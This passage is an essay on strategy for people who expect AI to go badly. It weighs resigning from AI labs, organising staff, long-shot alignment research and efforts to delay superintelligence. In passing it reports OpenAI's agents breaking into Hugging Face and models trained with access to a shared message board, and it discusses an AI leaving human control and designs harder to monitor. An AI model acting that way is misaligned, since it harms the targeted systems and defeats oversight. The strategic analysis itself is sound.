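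Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He calls everything else Plan C and expects much of humanity's chance of survival to come from it. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes a version in which the companies that care most about alignment build as large a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

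Plan C needs people inside those companies who understand the problem, and Alexander thinks SURA would remove them. SURA's supporters want to make a halt as likely as possible. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander argues that they would make a halt less likely and ruin the fallback too. He wants people to push for a halt and also prepare in case that fails.

This argument depends heavily on his optimism about the fallback. He gives a very good version of Plan C more than a 90% chance of working and puts his overall p(doom) at 25%, which leaves a 75% chance of a good outcome. If a halt has a 10% chance of happening and would end well 95% of the time (both figures are only illustrations), the fallback he actually expects, an ordinary Plan C, must succeed about 73% of the time. On these figures, an ordinary Plan C is almost 20 points less likely to work than a very good one, which gives capable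 staff a lot of room to improve its chances.

Oliver Habryka found this "extremely wild". He did not believe that a company with an expected lead of 6 to 12 months would solve alignment on its own. Mowshowitz is less sure that Plan C is doomed, and he thinks Alexander's strongest point is that much of humanity's chance lies there. But he doubts that the companies are competent enough to carry it out well. He also disagrees about what a few more resignations would do. He accepts that the fallback would suffer if everyone who cared about alignment quit, but he expects a reasonable amount of public quitting to help both plans, because it would alarm colleagues and managers as well as governments.

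There is some evidence for this. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz describes a conference that autumn at which lab employees were terrified and officials in Washington were paying attention. He credits both Coxon and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Coxon himself called such incidents "warning shots" that made it easier to imagine companies agreeing to slow down. Nobody can say how much each contributed, and conference guests are not a random sample. Still, it is easier to point to people whom a resignation alarmed than to a safety project that failed because Coxon or Robinson left.

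### How much would a resignation have to achieve?

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that whether to work for a halt or try to make the race go well depends mainly on how badly a person expects the race to end.

Suppose again that a halt has a 10% chance of happening and would end well 95% of the time. Suppose also that a well-known alignment researcher's resignation cuts the fallback's odds of success by 1%. That is a large effect for one person, but a smaller one would shrink the required gains in the table roughly in proportion. The resignation may also make a halt more likely. The middle columns show the total change in the chance of a good outcome, in percentage points.

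| Chance that the fallback succeeds | Halt no more likely | Halt 0.1 points more likely | Halt 0.5 points more likely | Gain in the chance of a halt needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | +0.09 | +0.46 | 0.01 points |
| 30% | −0.19 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.3 points |
| 90% | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 1.6 points |

Someone who gives the fallback a 1% chance should resign if that makes a halt even one hundredth of a percentage point more likely. Someone who gives it 90% needs an effect about 170 times larger, which one person is unlikely to have. At the 73% implied by Alexander's figures, resigning breaks even if it makes a halt about 0.8 percentage points more likely. So even if he accepted that a resignation makes a halt slightly more likely, he could still advise a friend to stay while a near-certain pessimist advised the same friend to resign.

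As the success curve predicts, people who think alignment is hard but manageable (the middle row) have the most to lose by leaving for the fallback.

Whether a pessimist should resign also depends on how likely a halt is to end well. In a discussion on *Seth Herd's Shortform*, one participant argued that people must shut AI development down if alignment is very hard, and should mainly work on alignment if it is easier. Another answered that a person could expect disaster and still think that government involvement would make things worse. In the table's terms, such a person doubts that a halt would end well. If a halt ended well only 5% of the time, the pessimist in the top row would need the resignation to make a halt about 0.2 points more likely, instead of 0.01. That is still less than the optimist would need, but a quiet departure would not have that much effect.

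The effect of leaving also depends on who takes the job next. Yair Halberstadt argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) that companies have plenty of brilliant applicants, so the post will go to someone equally skilled who does not care about existential risk. He would rather have a worried person there, doing research that might extend to superintelligence instead of "papering over the cracks in existing models". This is a reasonable argument for taking the job, but it also weakens Alexander's complaint that quitting wrecks the fallback. If the replacement is just as skilled, the company loses only the departing worker's concern about extinction. That concern matters much more in a job that involves choosing which problems a team studies than in one that involves carrying out other people's plans.

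Halberstadt's better point is that the press covers resignations, especially coordinated ones, while nobody notices an engineer who could have worked at Anthropic and chose not to. Remmelt Ellen's 2024 case against safety research at these companies, discussed earlier, rested on the legitimacy that safety staff lend their employers. Someone who never joins does withhold that legitimacy, but losing one unknown applicant makes little difference to the company. Halberstadt recommends that people announce their red lines before they start, so that they are already committed to a reason for leaving.

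Red lines also protect people from their own reasoning. Nobody can observe how a company would have behaved without a particular employee, so it is easy to imagine that it would have behaved much worse. *What just happened?* accuses people inside the companies of "extremely motivated reasoning" about this. Valuable shares and likeable colleagues give an employee a strong motive to settle on a figure near the bottom row of the table. Employees can guard against this by writing down their estimate, and the events that would change it, before the next awkward launch. Someone who has always said 5% and stays anyway should be able to name what they are achieving.

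### Staying and organising

In November 2026 Alexander proposed a middle course on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. After the argument over SURA, organisers on both sides had contacted him, and those who wanted to stay were increasingly interested in the methods of the labour movement. The Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff was already supporting interested employees.

He reads American labour law as already giving some protection to two or more workers who act together, even without a recognised union. A company may not fire them for belonging to a group, planning demands, or striking over workplace conditions. Several safety issues are also workplace issues, including protection for whistleblowers, the size of safety teams, and AI that automates the researchers' own jobs. Human extinction probably isn't one, because the law counts a general disaster as a workplace matter only if it damages the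 workplace more than everything else. Staff could still strike over it, but the company could then legally fire them.

Alexander thinks the legal details matter less than the scarcity of top AI researchers, who he says are worth tens of millions of dollars each. He adds that a company that fired dozens of them for striking would make national news. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin agrees that companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for "the bad guys". He wants more employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit in public.

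Researchers who threaten to leave together can have leverage that none of them has alone, because a company can replace one engineer over a few months far more easily than thirty senior researchers in a week. This seems compatible with Halberstadt's view that a company can easily replace anyone who turns a job down.

Organised staff could also make deals that executives can't. Alexander says negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. He imagines OpenAI ordering its researchers to adopt a "looped transformer", a design whose workings are harder to monitor, on the grounds that Anthropic will otherwise build one. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to strike if Anthropic built one, and neither company would then have to fear the other. Alexander admits that this example may be on the edge of what the law allows, and that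 Meta or DeepSeek could still build the design. At the extreme, he thinks two unions could negotiate the beginnings of a pause, which governments could build on.

For a pessimist, the value of organising depends on what the staff demand. Better audits and larger safety teams improve the fallback. If they raised its odds of success by 10%, the overall chance of a good outcome would rise by 1.8 points for someone who started at 30%, but by only 0.09 points for someone who started at 1%. The person at 1% would gain as much from making a halt 0.1 points more likely. Near-certain pessimists who organise should therefore press for agreements to stop, and for their employers to support laws that could enforce one. They might oppose proposals like the draft federal bill that Wiblin says Anthropic circulated. By his account, the government could stop a training run under the bill only by persuading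 a single federal court, and any stop order would expire after 45 days.

Organising also has risks. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, accusing them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* ("Head of OpenAI's safety department leaves the company"). Alexander says the accusations now seem to be false, and thinks a union would have made the company more careful. Robinson's experience suggests that people working from launch to launch have no time to organise. They also don't have long to begin, if Alexander is right that AI could start making them obsolete as soon as next year.

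Alexander passes on a recommendation that people who have decided to leave or blow the whistle first talk to Psst, a nonprofit that gives legal advice to technology workers. He warns that employees who complain internally and then leak are easy to identify, and that companies check whether anyone opened a leaked document unusually often. People who plan to quit may also get concessions by threatening to quit first.

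### Is it wrong to take part?

These arguments depend on the view that people should do whatever leads to the best result, but some of Alexander's critics think helping to build superintelligence is wrong even when it is expected to have the best result. Mowshowitz says he is no deontologist (someone who judges actions by rules instead of results), but he still thinks that building something that might kill everyone breaks a rule most people accept. He rejects the defence that somebody else would do it anyway. He was also appalled that Alexander compared working at a lab with paying to use its models, because a subscriber's money makes a tiny difference while an engineer builds the models.

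Buterin objects that every company can follow the reasoning behind Plan C, decide that it is the careful one, and conclude that it must stay ahead. He borrows a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as good arguments, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. He thinks Plan C is the second kind. He sees little practical difference between Alexander's plan and the cruder claim that America must dominate AI. Coxon's description of Anthropic closely fits Buterin's worry.

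*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes and then criticizes a reply in which Alexander says that he too prefers bargains in which everybody wins. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that the companies might fail to agree. These preferences rebut the charge that he wants a race, but they don't settle what a decent person may do once bargaining has failed. Pace finds Alexander's position on that question morally distasteful.

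The moral objection doesn't depend on near-certain pessimism. On Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, expected deaths exceed 800 million, and someone could easily think no private company may impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it. Conversely, a pessimist who cares only about results might stay at a company they think will probably kill everyone, if leaving would change nothing and they could do a little good there.

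It also applies more strongly to some jobs than others. Coxon was making the models more capable, so he was taking part directly. Someone who looks for hidden aims in a finished model takes part less directly. But if a company won't release a model until its safety staff have made it behave acceptably, their work contributes to the release. Critics of safety work on current models make this argument, as Halberstadt acknowledges, and it is the moral counterpart to the concern about capability spillover. Staff who can delay a launch or publish findings that embarrass their employer can answer it better than staff who can only fix what they are told to fix.

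A person with a purely moral objection can resign quietly. Coxon says that at first he meant only to leave, because he felt "I can't be part of this anymore". Leaving quietly would have satisfied his conscience but done almost nothing to make a halt more likely.

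## Are long shots a better bet than mainstream research?

A pessimist who leaves an AI company, or never joins one, still has to decide what to work on. Most alignment researchers study and improve today's models, and each result adds a little to what the field knows. A few work on long shots, which their advocates often call "moonshots". A long shot usually achieves less than ordinary research, but someone who expects humanity to lose on the present course has less reason to care about the typical result.

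### Why a losing side should accept more risk

Suppose humanity survives only if its research plan scores at least 100. A safe plan scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of its results fall between 40 and 60. A riskier plan scores 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 30. If both follow a bell curve, the safe plan reaches 100 about 3 times in 10 million, and the riskier one about 2.3% of the time.

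| Score needed | Safe plan succeeds | Riskier plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84% | 50% |
| 50 | 50% | 37% |
| 55 | 31% | 31% |
| 60 | 16% | 25% |
| 70 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.00003% | 2.3% |

The riskier plan is the better choice only if the required score is above 55. The bell curve also exaggerates the gap between the plans' chances of reaching 100, because its tails thin out so fast. If there is a 1% chance that the safe plan's results vary more than people think, and as much as the riskier plan's, its chance of reaching 100 rises to about 0.05%, but the riskier plan is still almost fifty times more likely to succeed.

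In ice hockey, for example, a team that is losing near the end can "pull the goalie", replacing its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) used data from a season of North American professional games to work out when to do this. With both teams at full strength, each has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Pulling the goalie raises this to 1.97% for the losing team and 4.30% for its opponent, so the losing team should expect to fall further behind. The move can still make sense because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, and a draw is much better than either.

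Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of the game, comparing at each step the league points a team could expect from pulling the goalie and from waiting. They found that a team one goal down should pull the goalie with 6 minutes and 10 seconds left, whereas coaches typically waited until the last minute or so. A team two goals down should do it with 13 minutes left. If goals were half as common, even a team one goal down should do it with more than 12 minutes left, since it would be less likely to score by playing normally. By the same logic, people should turn to long shots earlier the further behind they think humanity is, and the slower they think ordinary research is going.

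Asness and Brown suggest that coaches wait because they want to look competent, and critics notice a failed gamble more than a missed chance. They quote the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Researchers probably face similar pressure. Someone who spends three years on an odd theory without results may struggle to get another grant, while someone who publishes modest improvements usually will not. If so, researchers try fewer long shots than their own beliefs would justify.

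### When the argument applies

The hockey argument works because the losing team has almost nothing left to lose. Asness and Brown point out that investors are not in that position, since a 5% loss this quarter means 5% less money forever. A near-certain pessimist thinks humanity is much closer to the hockey team's situation, but humanity could still lose whatever chance of survival remains.

Suppose a long shot has a 1% chance of solving alignment but lowers humanity's other chances if it fails. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance without it should refuse the gamble if failure would cut that chance by more than about 1% of its value. Someone who puts that chance at 5% should accept a cut of up to 19% of its value. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should accept the gamble even if failure would destroy every other chance.

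This makes desperate gambles dangerous. If the person at 0.1% gambles and the person at 50% was right, humanity's chance falls from 50% to 1%. A hockey coach risks only his own team's game, but someone who gambles with superintelligence does it on everyone's behalf, including people who think there is plenty left to lose. A long shot is therefore much easier to justify if its failure wouldn't reduce other people's chances. Most theoretical research meets this condition because it uses little besides money and the researchers' time.

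A long shot also needs some possible result that is good enough. Someone who barely understands a project might think it could score anywhere from 0 to 90, but that wide range still gives it no chance of reaching 100. A long shot's supporters should be able to describe how it would help produce an aligned superintelligence if everything went well, and to count the assumptions this requires, as Yudkowsky warned people to do.

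### A goal written entirely in mathematics

Tamsin Leake, whose alignment research the Long-Term Future Fund had supported, announced a new nonprofit in *Orthogonal*. Under the plan Leake explained in *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, researchers would write a goal in pure mathematics that leads to a good world when an AI pursues it, and then build an AI that pursues it. Leake distrusts goals that refer to concepts inside an AI's own understanding, because those concepts may change as the AI learns and improves itself.

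Orthogonal's proposal for the first half is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. It tries to avoid writing down human values by referring to what a particular person would say:

1. A computer generates a large block of random data, so long that it almost certainly appears nowhere else in the universe. The data works as a label for one person at one moment. After a set time, that person saves an answer.
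2. The AI's goal is a formula that asks what the person would have answered if the random data had been a question instead, such as a request for a good way of rating the AI's actions.
3. To pin this down, the formula covers all possible universes that a computer could simulate. It looks for simple programs that can find the random data in such a universe and swap it for the question.
4. The imagined person can answer with a formula that puts another question to another imagined version of the same person. By passing notes along in this way, they can think for as long as they need.
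5. The final answer is a rating of possible actions, and the AI takes the action that it guesses would rate highest.

The AI only has to guess how these imagined conversations would turn out, without anyone running them, and its guesses should improve as it learns more.

Leake and Persson's *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* sets out the mathematics but leaves some parts open. They assume that people can compute a certain code that the AI cannot, perhaps by using a quantum computer and restricting the AI to an ordinary one. They are also unsure how to combine ratings that disagree. Their biggest assumption is that the AI will faithfully pursue whatever rating it receives. Building such an AI is the second half of Orthogonal's plan, and nobody knows how to do it.

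Readers had doubts about the first half too. One wrote that human morality relies on fuzzy recognition that does not compress into simple mathematics, and expected any formula for it to fail. QACI partly avoids this problem because its formula only has to locate a person who can think about morality. QACI would still depend on that person's judgement, and on whether the imagined conversations go wrong after many rounds.

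Leake wrote of the plan, "Yes, we still mostly die", and guessed that it might save fewer than 10% of possible futures, though it would account for most of the ones that survive. This gives a pessimist good reason to do the research, but not necessarily to launch the resulting AI. Leake believes the AI would have to leave human control and improve itself enormously to save the world. One reader replied that launching it today would be reckless even for people who trusted the design, because they might be wrong. By the arithmetic above, only someone who was sure that humanity had almost no other chance could justify the launch.

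Leake's LessWrong profile has no post announcing a finished version of QACI or an AI that could pursue such a goal. It is unclear whether anyone is still working on the proposal in late 2026.

### Proof before action

Safeguarded AI is a much larger bet, with £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of risky research. The software engineer David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed the programme and published its first plan in early 2024. It would let people use a powerful AI without having to trust its motives:

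1. Experts build a mathematical model of part of the world, such as an electricity grid.
2. They write a safety specification, for example an upper limit on the probability that the AI does more harm than doing nothing would.
3. An AI proposes a way of running the grid, together with a certificate, a piece of mathematics that is hard to find but easy to check.
4. A small trusted program, the gatekeeper, checks the certificate. The proposal takes effect only if it passes.

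The long shot had a political aim as well as a technical one. davidad hoped that successful demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

ARIA has since given up much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a round of funding for teams to train specialised AI systems, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that the leading companies' models had kept beating his expectations, so the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive anyway. He would more likely than not have chosen no teams. ARIA moved the £18 million to mathematical software tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids. It had planned that round on the assumption that companies might not make powerful AI with dangerous uses openly available,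 which the pace of progress had proved false, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, adds in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct, and it is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. davidad is now an adviser, and the programme will end in late 2027.

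In effect, ARIA exchanged a riskier plan for a safer one. The new tools could do a lot of good within a few years, and software with fewer flaws would make break-ins like the one at Hugging Face harder. But the tools are much less likely than the riskier plan to determine whether humanity survives superintelligence. A proof covers only what the specification mentions, and a superintelligence could do harm in ways nobody had thought to specify. A near-certain pessimist could reasonably regret the change, though ARIA had good reasons for it.

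### Overlooked ideas

AE Studio, a software consultancy, says it once hoped that brain-computer interfaces would make people clever enough to help solve alignment, and turned to alignment directly when that technology looked too slow. It funds the research from its consulting profits and looks for promising ideas that few other people are working on. It offers engineers to theorists who need them, builds quick prototypes and continues with whatever works. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, part of a survey of AI safety projects, estimates that about 15 people work on this full time.

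Its best-known project is self-other overlap, which was inspired by research on empathy and altruism in the human brain. Carauleanu's *Self-Other Overlap* describes the aim as a model whose internal representations are similar when it reasons about itself and about others. Researchers compare the model's internal activity on matched prompts, some about itself and some about others, and train it to make the two more alike. They hope that a model which treats other people's beliefs much like its own will find it harder to deceive them.

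A capable system still has to distinguish what it knows from what other people know, if only to explain things to them. Tests on today's language models can show whether the training reduces deception now, but not whether it would in a system that had a lot to gain from deceiving people. AE Studio is still working on alignment and lists collaborators from Anthropic, Redwood Research, Princeton and Los Alamos.

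The survey lists AE Studio's work as targeting the average case, which makes it a slightly odd choice for a near-certain pessimist, who expects alignment to be much harder than average. The company also prefers methods that improve both a model's capabilities and its alignment. This deliberate capability spillover puts some of the risk on other people, even though the company funds the work.

### Many bets at once

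Nobody can say which of these projects, if any, will work, and some researchers see that as a reason to try as many as possible. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, a 2022 post from the alignment start-up Conjecture, argues for this using the history of science. Copernicus's Sun-centred system at first predicted the planets less accurately than the old one, and computer science grew out of a dry dispute over the foundations of mathematics. The post rates none of the alignment proposals then available, including Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, as a good bet, but calls for more people to work on nearly all of them. It predicts that unconvincing ideas will contribute pieces of a solution, and favours a varied group of researchers over a group of the cleverest ones, because working from a single angle reveals less and less.

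If fifty projects each have a 1% chance of solving alignment and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 39.5%.

But the projects are not independent. Orthogonal, Safeguarded AI and AE Studio all need enough time, and they all need the people who build superintelligence to use their results. Suppose that in 90% of possible futures superintelligence comes too soon for any of the fifty projects. Then the chance of success cannot exceed 10%, however many projects there are. If each project has a 10% chance in the remaining futures, it still has a 1% chance overall, and the fifty together have a 9.9% chance. The first ten alone have a 6.5% chance, so the other forty add only 3.4 percentage points.

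Variety helps if projects fail for different reasons. If ten of the fifty projects depended on a separate condition that also holds in 10% of futures, the chance that at least one project works would rise from 9.9% to 15.7%, even though each project would be no more likely to work. A funder should therefore ask what would make all of its projects fail at once, and look for a project that would still work in that case. If the threat is short timelines, that might be a project that could finish within a year.

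A reader of Conjecture's post suggested that at least a few people should try to prove alignment impossible, because otherwise the whole field is betting that a solution exists. Such a proof would be valuable in exactly the cases where every other project fails.

### Telling a good long shot from a bad one

Many great ideas looked like rubbish at first, but another reader of the same post pointed out that many bad ideas did too. The reader added that historical examples make odd ideas look more promising than they are, because an idea could succeed by solving any important problem. But alignment researchers have to solve one particular problem, and soon. The reader did not think they should aim for "wacky long-shots", even if some good ideas look like that from outside.

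This objection can greatly weaken the case for making many bets. Suppose only one odd-looking idea in a hundred has a 1% chance of solving alignment, and the rest have none. If a funder chooses fifty at random, the chance that at least one works is about 0.5%, compared with 39.5% if all fifty had a 1% chance. Careful selection then helps far more than funding extra projects.

Asness and Brown used 2,206 minutes of play in which one team had pulled its goalie, all from a single season, to estimate when a losing hockey team should do so. Another statistician caught a data error in an early draft, and correcting it moved the best moment from 5:40 to 6:10 before the end. When they lowered the losing team's scoring rate by a quarter, which sharply cut the benefit of a sixth attacker, the best moment was still about four minutes from the end. Nobody can check an alignment project in this way, because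 nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence.

Researchers can still find out early that a bet is failing. AE Studio can test whether its training reduces deception in a current model. Orthogonal could have tried parts of QACI on easier problems first, as one of its readers suggested. ARIA's cancelled funding round is the best example, because davidad knew what the money was meant to buy and could see that the companies were about to provide it. He had not realised they could stop so late until a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Long shots need supporters who will ask this, because people can always justify one more year on a project with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

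### When ordinary research is the better bet

Ordinary research is the better bet if alignment is only moderately hard. In the example at the start of this section, if the required score is 50, the safe plan succeeds half the time and the riskier plan succeeds only 37% of the time. Most people are unsure how hard alignment is, so they have to weigh both possibilities.

| Chance that 50 is enough (otherwise 100) | Safe plan succeeds | Riskier plan succeeds |
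|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

The two plans are equally good when there is about a 15% chance that a score of 50 is enough. A person can therefore be right to do ordinary research even if they think alignment is probably far too hard for it. Soares puts the chance of catastrophe on the present course at 95% or more, which fits the second row, where the long shot is only slightly better. His skills, or a good opening on a conventional project, could easily outweigh that difference.

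As the hopeful case becomes less likely, the long shot's advantage grows, but the long shot also becomes harder to believe in. Someone who puts humanity's overall chance at 0.1% cannot also think that somebody is competently pursuing a plan with a 2.3% chance of success. They must think either that the long shots under way are nearly as hopeless as ordinary research, or that a much better one exists and nobody is trying it.

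## Is buying time worth more than doing research?

A pessimist who thinks no research project is worth pursuing can still try to delay superintelligence, as MIRI has been doing since 2023. But a delay saves nobody in the long run unless people use it well, so the value of a halt depends on both how likely it is and what happens afterwards.

### What a halt adds to the chance of success

Let *h* be the chance of a halt, *s* the chance that humanity solves alignment if a halt comes first, and *u* the chance that it does so without one. The overall chance of success is

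*P* = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × *u*

Suppose a near-certain pessimist puts *h* at 5%, *s* at 40% and *u* at 0.5%. Futures with a halt contribute 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 percentage points, and futures without one contribute 0.95 × 0.005, or about half a point. *P* is therefore about 2.5%, and four fifths of it comes from futures with a halt, which the pessimist considers very unlikely.

One more percentage point of *h* adds 0.395 points to *P* (the difference between *s* and *u*). One more point of *s* adds only 0.05, because a halt probably won't happen, and one more point of *u* adds 0.95. But adding a point to *u* means tripling it, from 0.5% to 1.5%, while adding a point to *h* means going from 5% to 6%. Which one to work on depends on how many points a year of someone's effort would add to each, and nobody has measured that. Comparing doublings of the odds is a fairer starting point. The table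 keeps *h* at 5% and *s* at 40%, and gives the gains in *P* in percentage points.

| Chance without a halt (*u*) | Overall chance (*P*) | Gain from doubling the odds of a halt | Gain from doubling the odds of success without a halt | Gain from doubling the odds of success after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 6.8% | 1.6 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 30.5% | 0.5 | 15.3 | 0.9 |
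| 60% | 59% | −0.9 | 14.3 | 0.9 |

For the person in the top row, doubling the odds of a halt is worth almost four times as much as doubling the odds of solving alignment without one. Some research helps whether or not there is a halt. A project that doubled the odds of solving alignment in both cases would gain 1.3 points, still less than the 1.8 from doubling the odds of a halt.

Soares's public figure of at least 95% would put him roughly in the second row. In that row, research that helps in both cases is worth about three times as much as the halt, if the doublings are equally hard. His 95% therefore justifies MIRI's change of strategy only when combined with MIRI's view that the public had become easier to persuade.

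A halt does not improve the chance of success if *s* is no higher than *u*, for example because research stalls when it feels less urgent. Its only benefit is then the years people live during the halt, which is still a great deal to someone who expects everyone to die otherwise. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of a ten-year halt by one percentage point adds about 800 million years of life in expectation. Someone who expects AI to go well has to subtract the years lost by people who would die waiting for its benefits.

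In the bottom row, a halt lowers the chance of success. Someone could believe this if they thought a halt would put less careful people in the lead. The value of *s* depends largely on what researchers would have to achieve before anyone could safely lift a halt, which the next section discusses.

### The argument for moving researchers

In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez announced that they would no longer urge almost all technical people to work on the core of the alignment problem. They now thought that 40–60% of alignment researchers should focus on buying time, compared with the 20% or so already doing so. They assumed that AI as capable as people was probably 5 to 15 years away and that existing approaches to alignment were unlikely to work.

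Much of the work they had in mind was still technical. They wanted researchers to turn abstract worries into experiments that would convince sceptical engineers, develop tests that show when a model is dangerous, and explain the problem to staff at AI companies.

The main argument for buying time was that a delay gives everyone else in the field more time to work. Suppose the field has 300 researchers, a common estimate at the time, and all are equally productive. A researcher who delays superintelligence by 1/300 of a year, or about 29 hours, gives the field as much research time as they would have contributed in a year.

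The case for buying time gets stronger for most researchers if a few are far better than the rest. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that the best are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. If 10 of the 300 are worth 100 median researchers each, the whole field does 1,290 median researchers' work in a year. A median researcher could then match a year of their own research by causing a delay of about seven hours, while one of the top ten would have to cause a delay of four weeks. So Larsen and colleagues advised anyone with a reasonable chance of being among the best to stay in research, and the rest to buy time for them. They thought six to twelve months of trying would often show who had that chance, but admitted it was extremely hard to tell which of the top tenth of junior researchers would become the best.

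They also valued a year just before superintelligence more than an earlier year. By then the field would be larger and would know which designs the companies were using. It might also have AI assistants, which could make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable. This part of the argument appeals more to moderately worried people. Near-certain pessimists, who distrust both AI assistants and tests on weaker systems, would still value the last year more than the others, but not ten times as much.

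In a footnote, the three roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time yields 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They called the estimate conservative and said they were revising it. In a field of 300 equal researchers, it implies that one person could delay superintelligence by two to six days with a year's work, or by less if the extra hours come late and count for more. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF hastened superintelligence by a few days. It would be surprising if an average alignment researcher could delay it by that much in a year.

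### Three hundred people against thirty thousand

One reader compared the 300 alignment researchers with the perhaps 30,000 people advancing AI. If those 30,000 contribute equally, persuading one of them to stop for a year delays progress by 1/30,000 of a year, or about 18 minutes. That gives each of the 300 researchers 18 more minutes, which adds up to 1% of a year of one researcher's work. An average alignment researcher would therefore have to persuade a hundred people to stop for a year to match a year of their own research.

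Another reader thought this was confused because the number of people building AI doesn't affect how long a delay has to be. That is correct, since the break-even point is 29 hours with either 3,000 or 30,000 builders. But a delay is harder to cause when more people and money are pushing the other way. A third reader guessed that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment research, while 3,000 were advancing AI. If so, the other 270 would have little to lose by trying to influence the 3,000.

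The hundredfold disadvantage applies to someone who persuades engineers one at a time. A law, or an order from a company's chief executive, can stop thousands of people at once. John Wentworth made a similar point in a conversation with Larsen about the essay, comparing buying time to selling software to hospitals. A sensible seller finds out who decides on purchases at each hospital and talks to that person, rather than buying general advertisements. Wentworth thought 80% of the value of buying time lay in identifying which people had to make which decisions, and he rarely saw its supporters do this.

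Larsen agreed that it was better to reach the decision-makers directly, but thought their decisions mattered so much that even indirect influence was worth having. Asked for an example, he imagined an OpenAI employee who notices during a training run that a model's abilities are rising sharply. The employee stops the run and shows the leadership a graph. OpenAI tells DeepMind, and both companies stop building larger models. They have roughly six months before the next competitor catches up, and they use that time to solve alignment with the help of their existing systems.

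Wentworth doubted that a company would behave so sensibly. He said organisations of more than about a hundred people almost never do, because staff come to work on whatever makes them look good to people who can't follow the details. If a company rewards teams for passing safety tests, the teams will build models that pass the tests. He had more hope for a rule against publishing advances in capability, since anyone can see when a company has broken it.

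### How warnings can speed up the race

The most serious objection was that people who try to buy time often speed up AI development instead. Oliver Habryka thought the world would be a lot worse if more people followed the advice to buy time, even though he counted it among the best things he could do himself. He argued that warning people about very powerful AI mostly makes them want to help build it, so that they can have a say in how the world uses it.

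Wentworth's example was Elon Musk, who became convinced early on that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Musk decided the danger was that too few people would have access to the technology, and he helped found OpenAI. Wentworth said it was not an uncommon view that this had plausibly done more harm than all the alignment community's other warnings had done good. Nobody can check that, since another company might have taken OpenAI's place, but the example shows that a warning can convince someone and still have the opposite of its intended effect.

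Habryka also worried about how campaigning would affect the people giving the warnings. A movement that needs political influence is tempted to exaggerate, and he thought such a movement would drive away people with integrity and understand the problem less clearly. He pointed out that environmentalists did much to turn the public against nuclear power. He had also seen researchers recast alignment arguments as machine-learning papers, which left readers thinking that a little training on human feedback would solve the problem.

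A researcher at an AI company ran an experiment that supports part of this. He asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on alignment, and only two gave one that he didn't think was clearly flawed. Many had no good answer when he said that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, seemed to do what its users wanted when it was able to, and asked why larger versions would be different. He concluded that large-scale outreach would mostly spread bad arguments and probably do net harm. He was the only judge, and one reader replied that people can do useful research without being able to argue for it, and could learn to argue for it in a few months. Still, an engineer persuaded by a bad argument may change their mind as soon as they hear a good reply.

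These objections count more against recruiting hundreds of average advocates than against buying time itself. Habryka thought people in roughly the top third might do more of it. Another reader doubted that anyone who changed career because of this essay would be good at the new job, and thought the three had reinvented AI governance without learning what was already known.

Larsen and colleagues worried that if only the most careful companies slow down, a less careful one may reach advanced AI first. Larsen considered this risk the strongest argument against buying time, though the group guessed that the careful companies were more than six months ahead. One reader added that a careful company that slows down early uses up the lead it will need at the end. Another noted that antitrust law might prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down, and suggested changing the law.

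### OpenAI and Anthropic slow down

Four years later, the companies themselves were talking about slowing down. In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies circulated a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for preparations in case a slowdown became necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it that August in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the public had learned that the company had trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board. Mowshowitz says this made many people far more alarmed.

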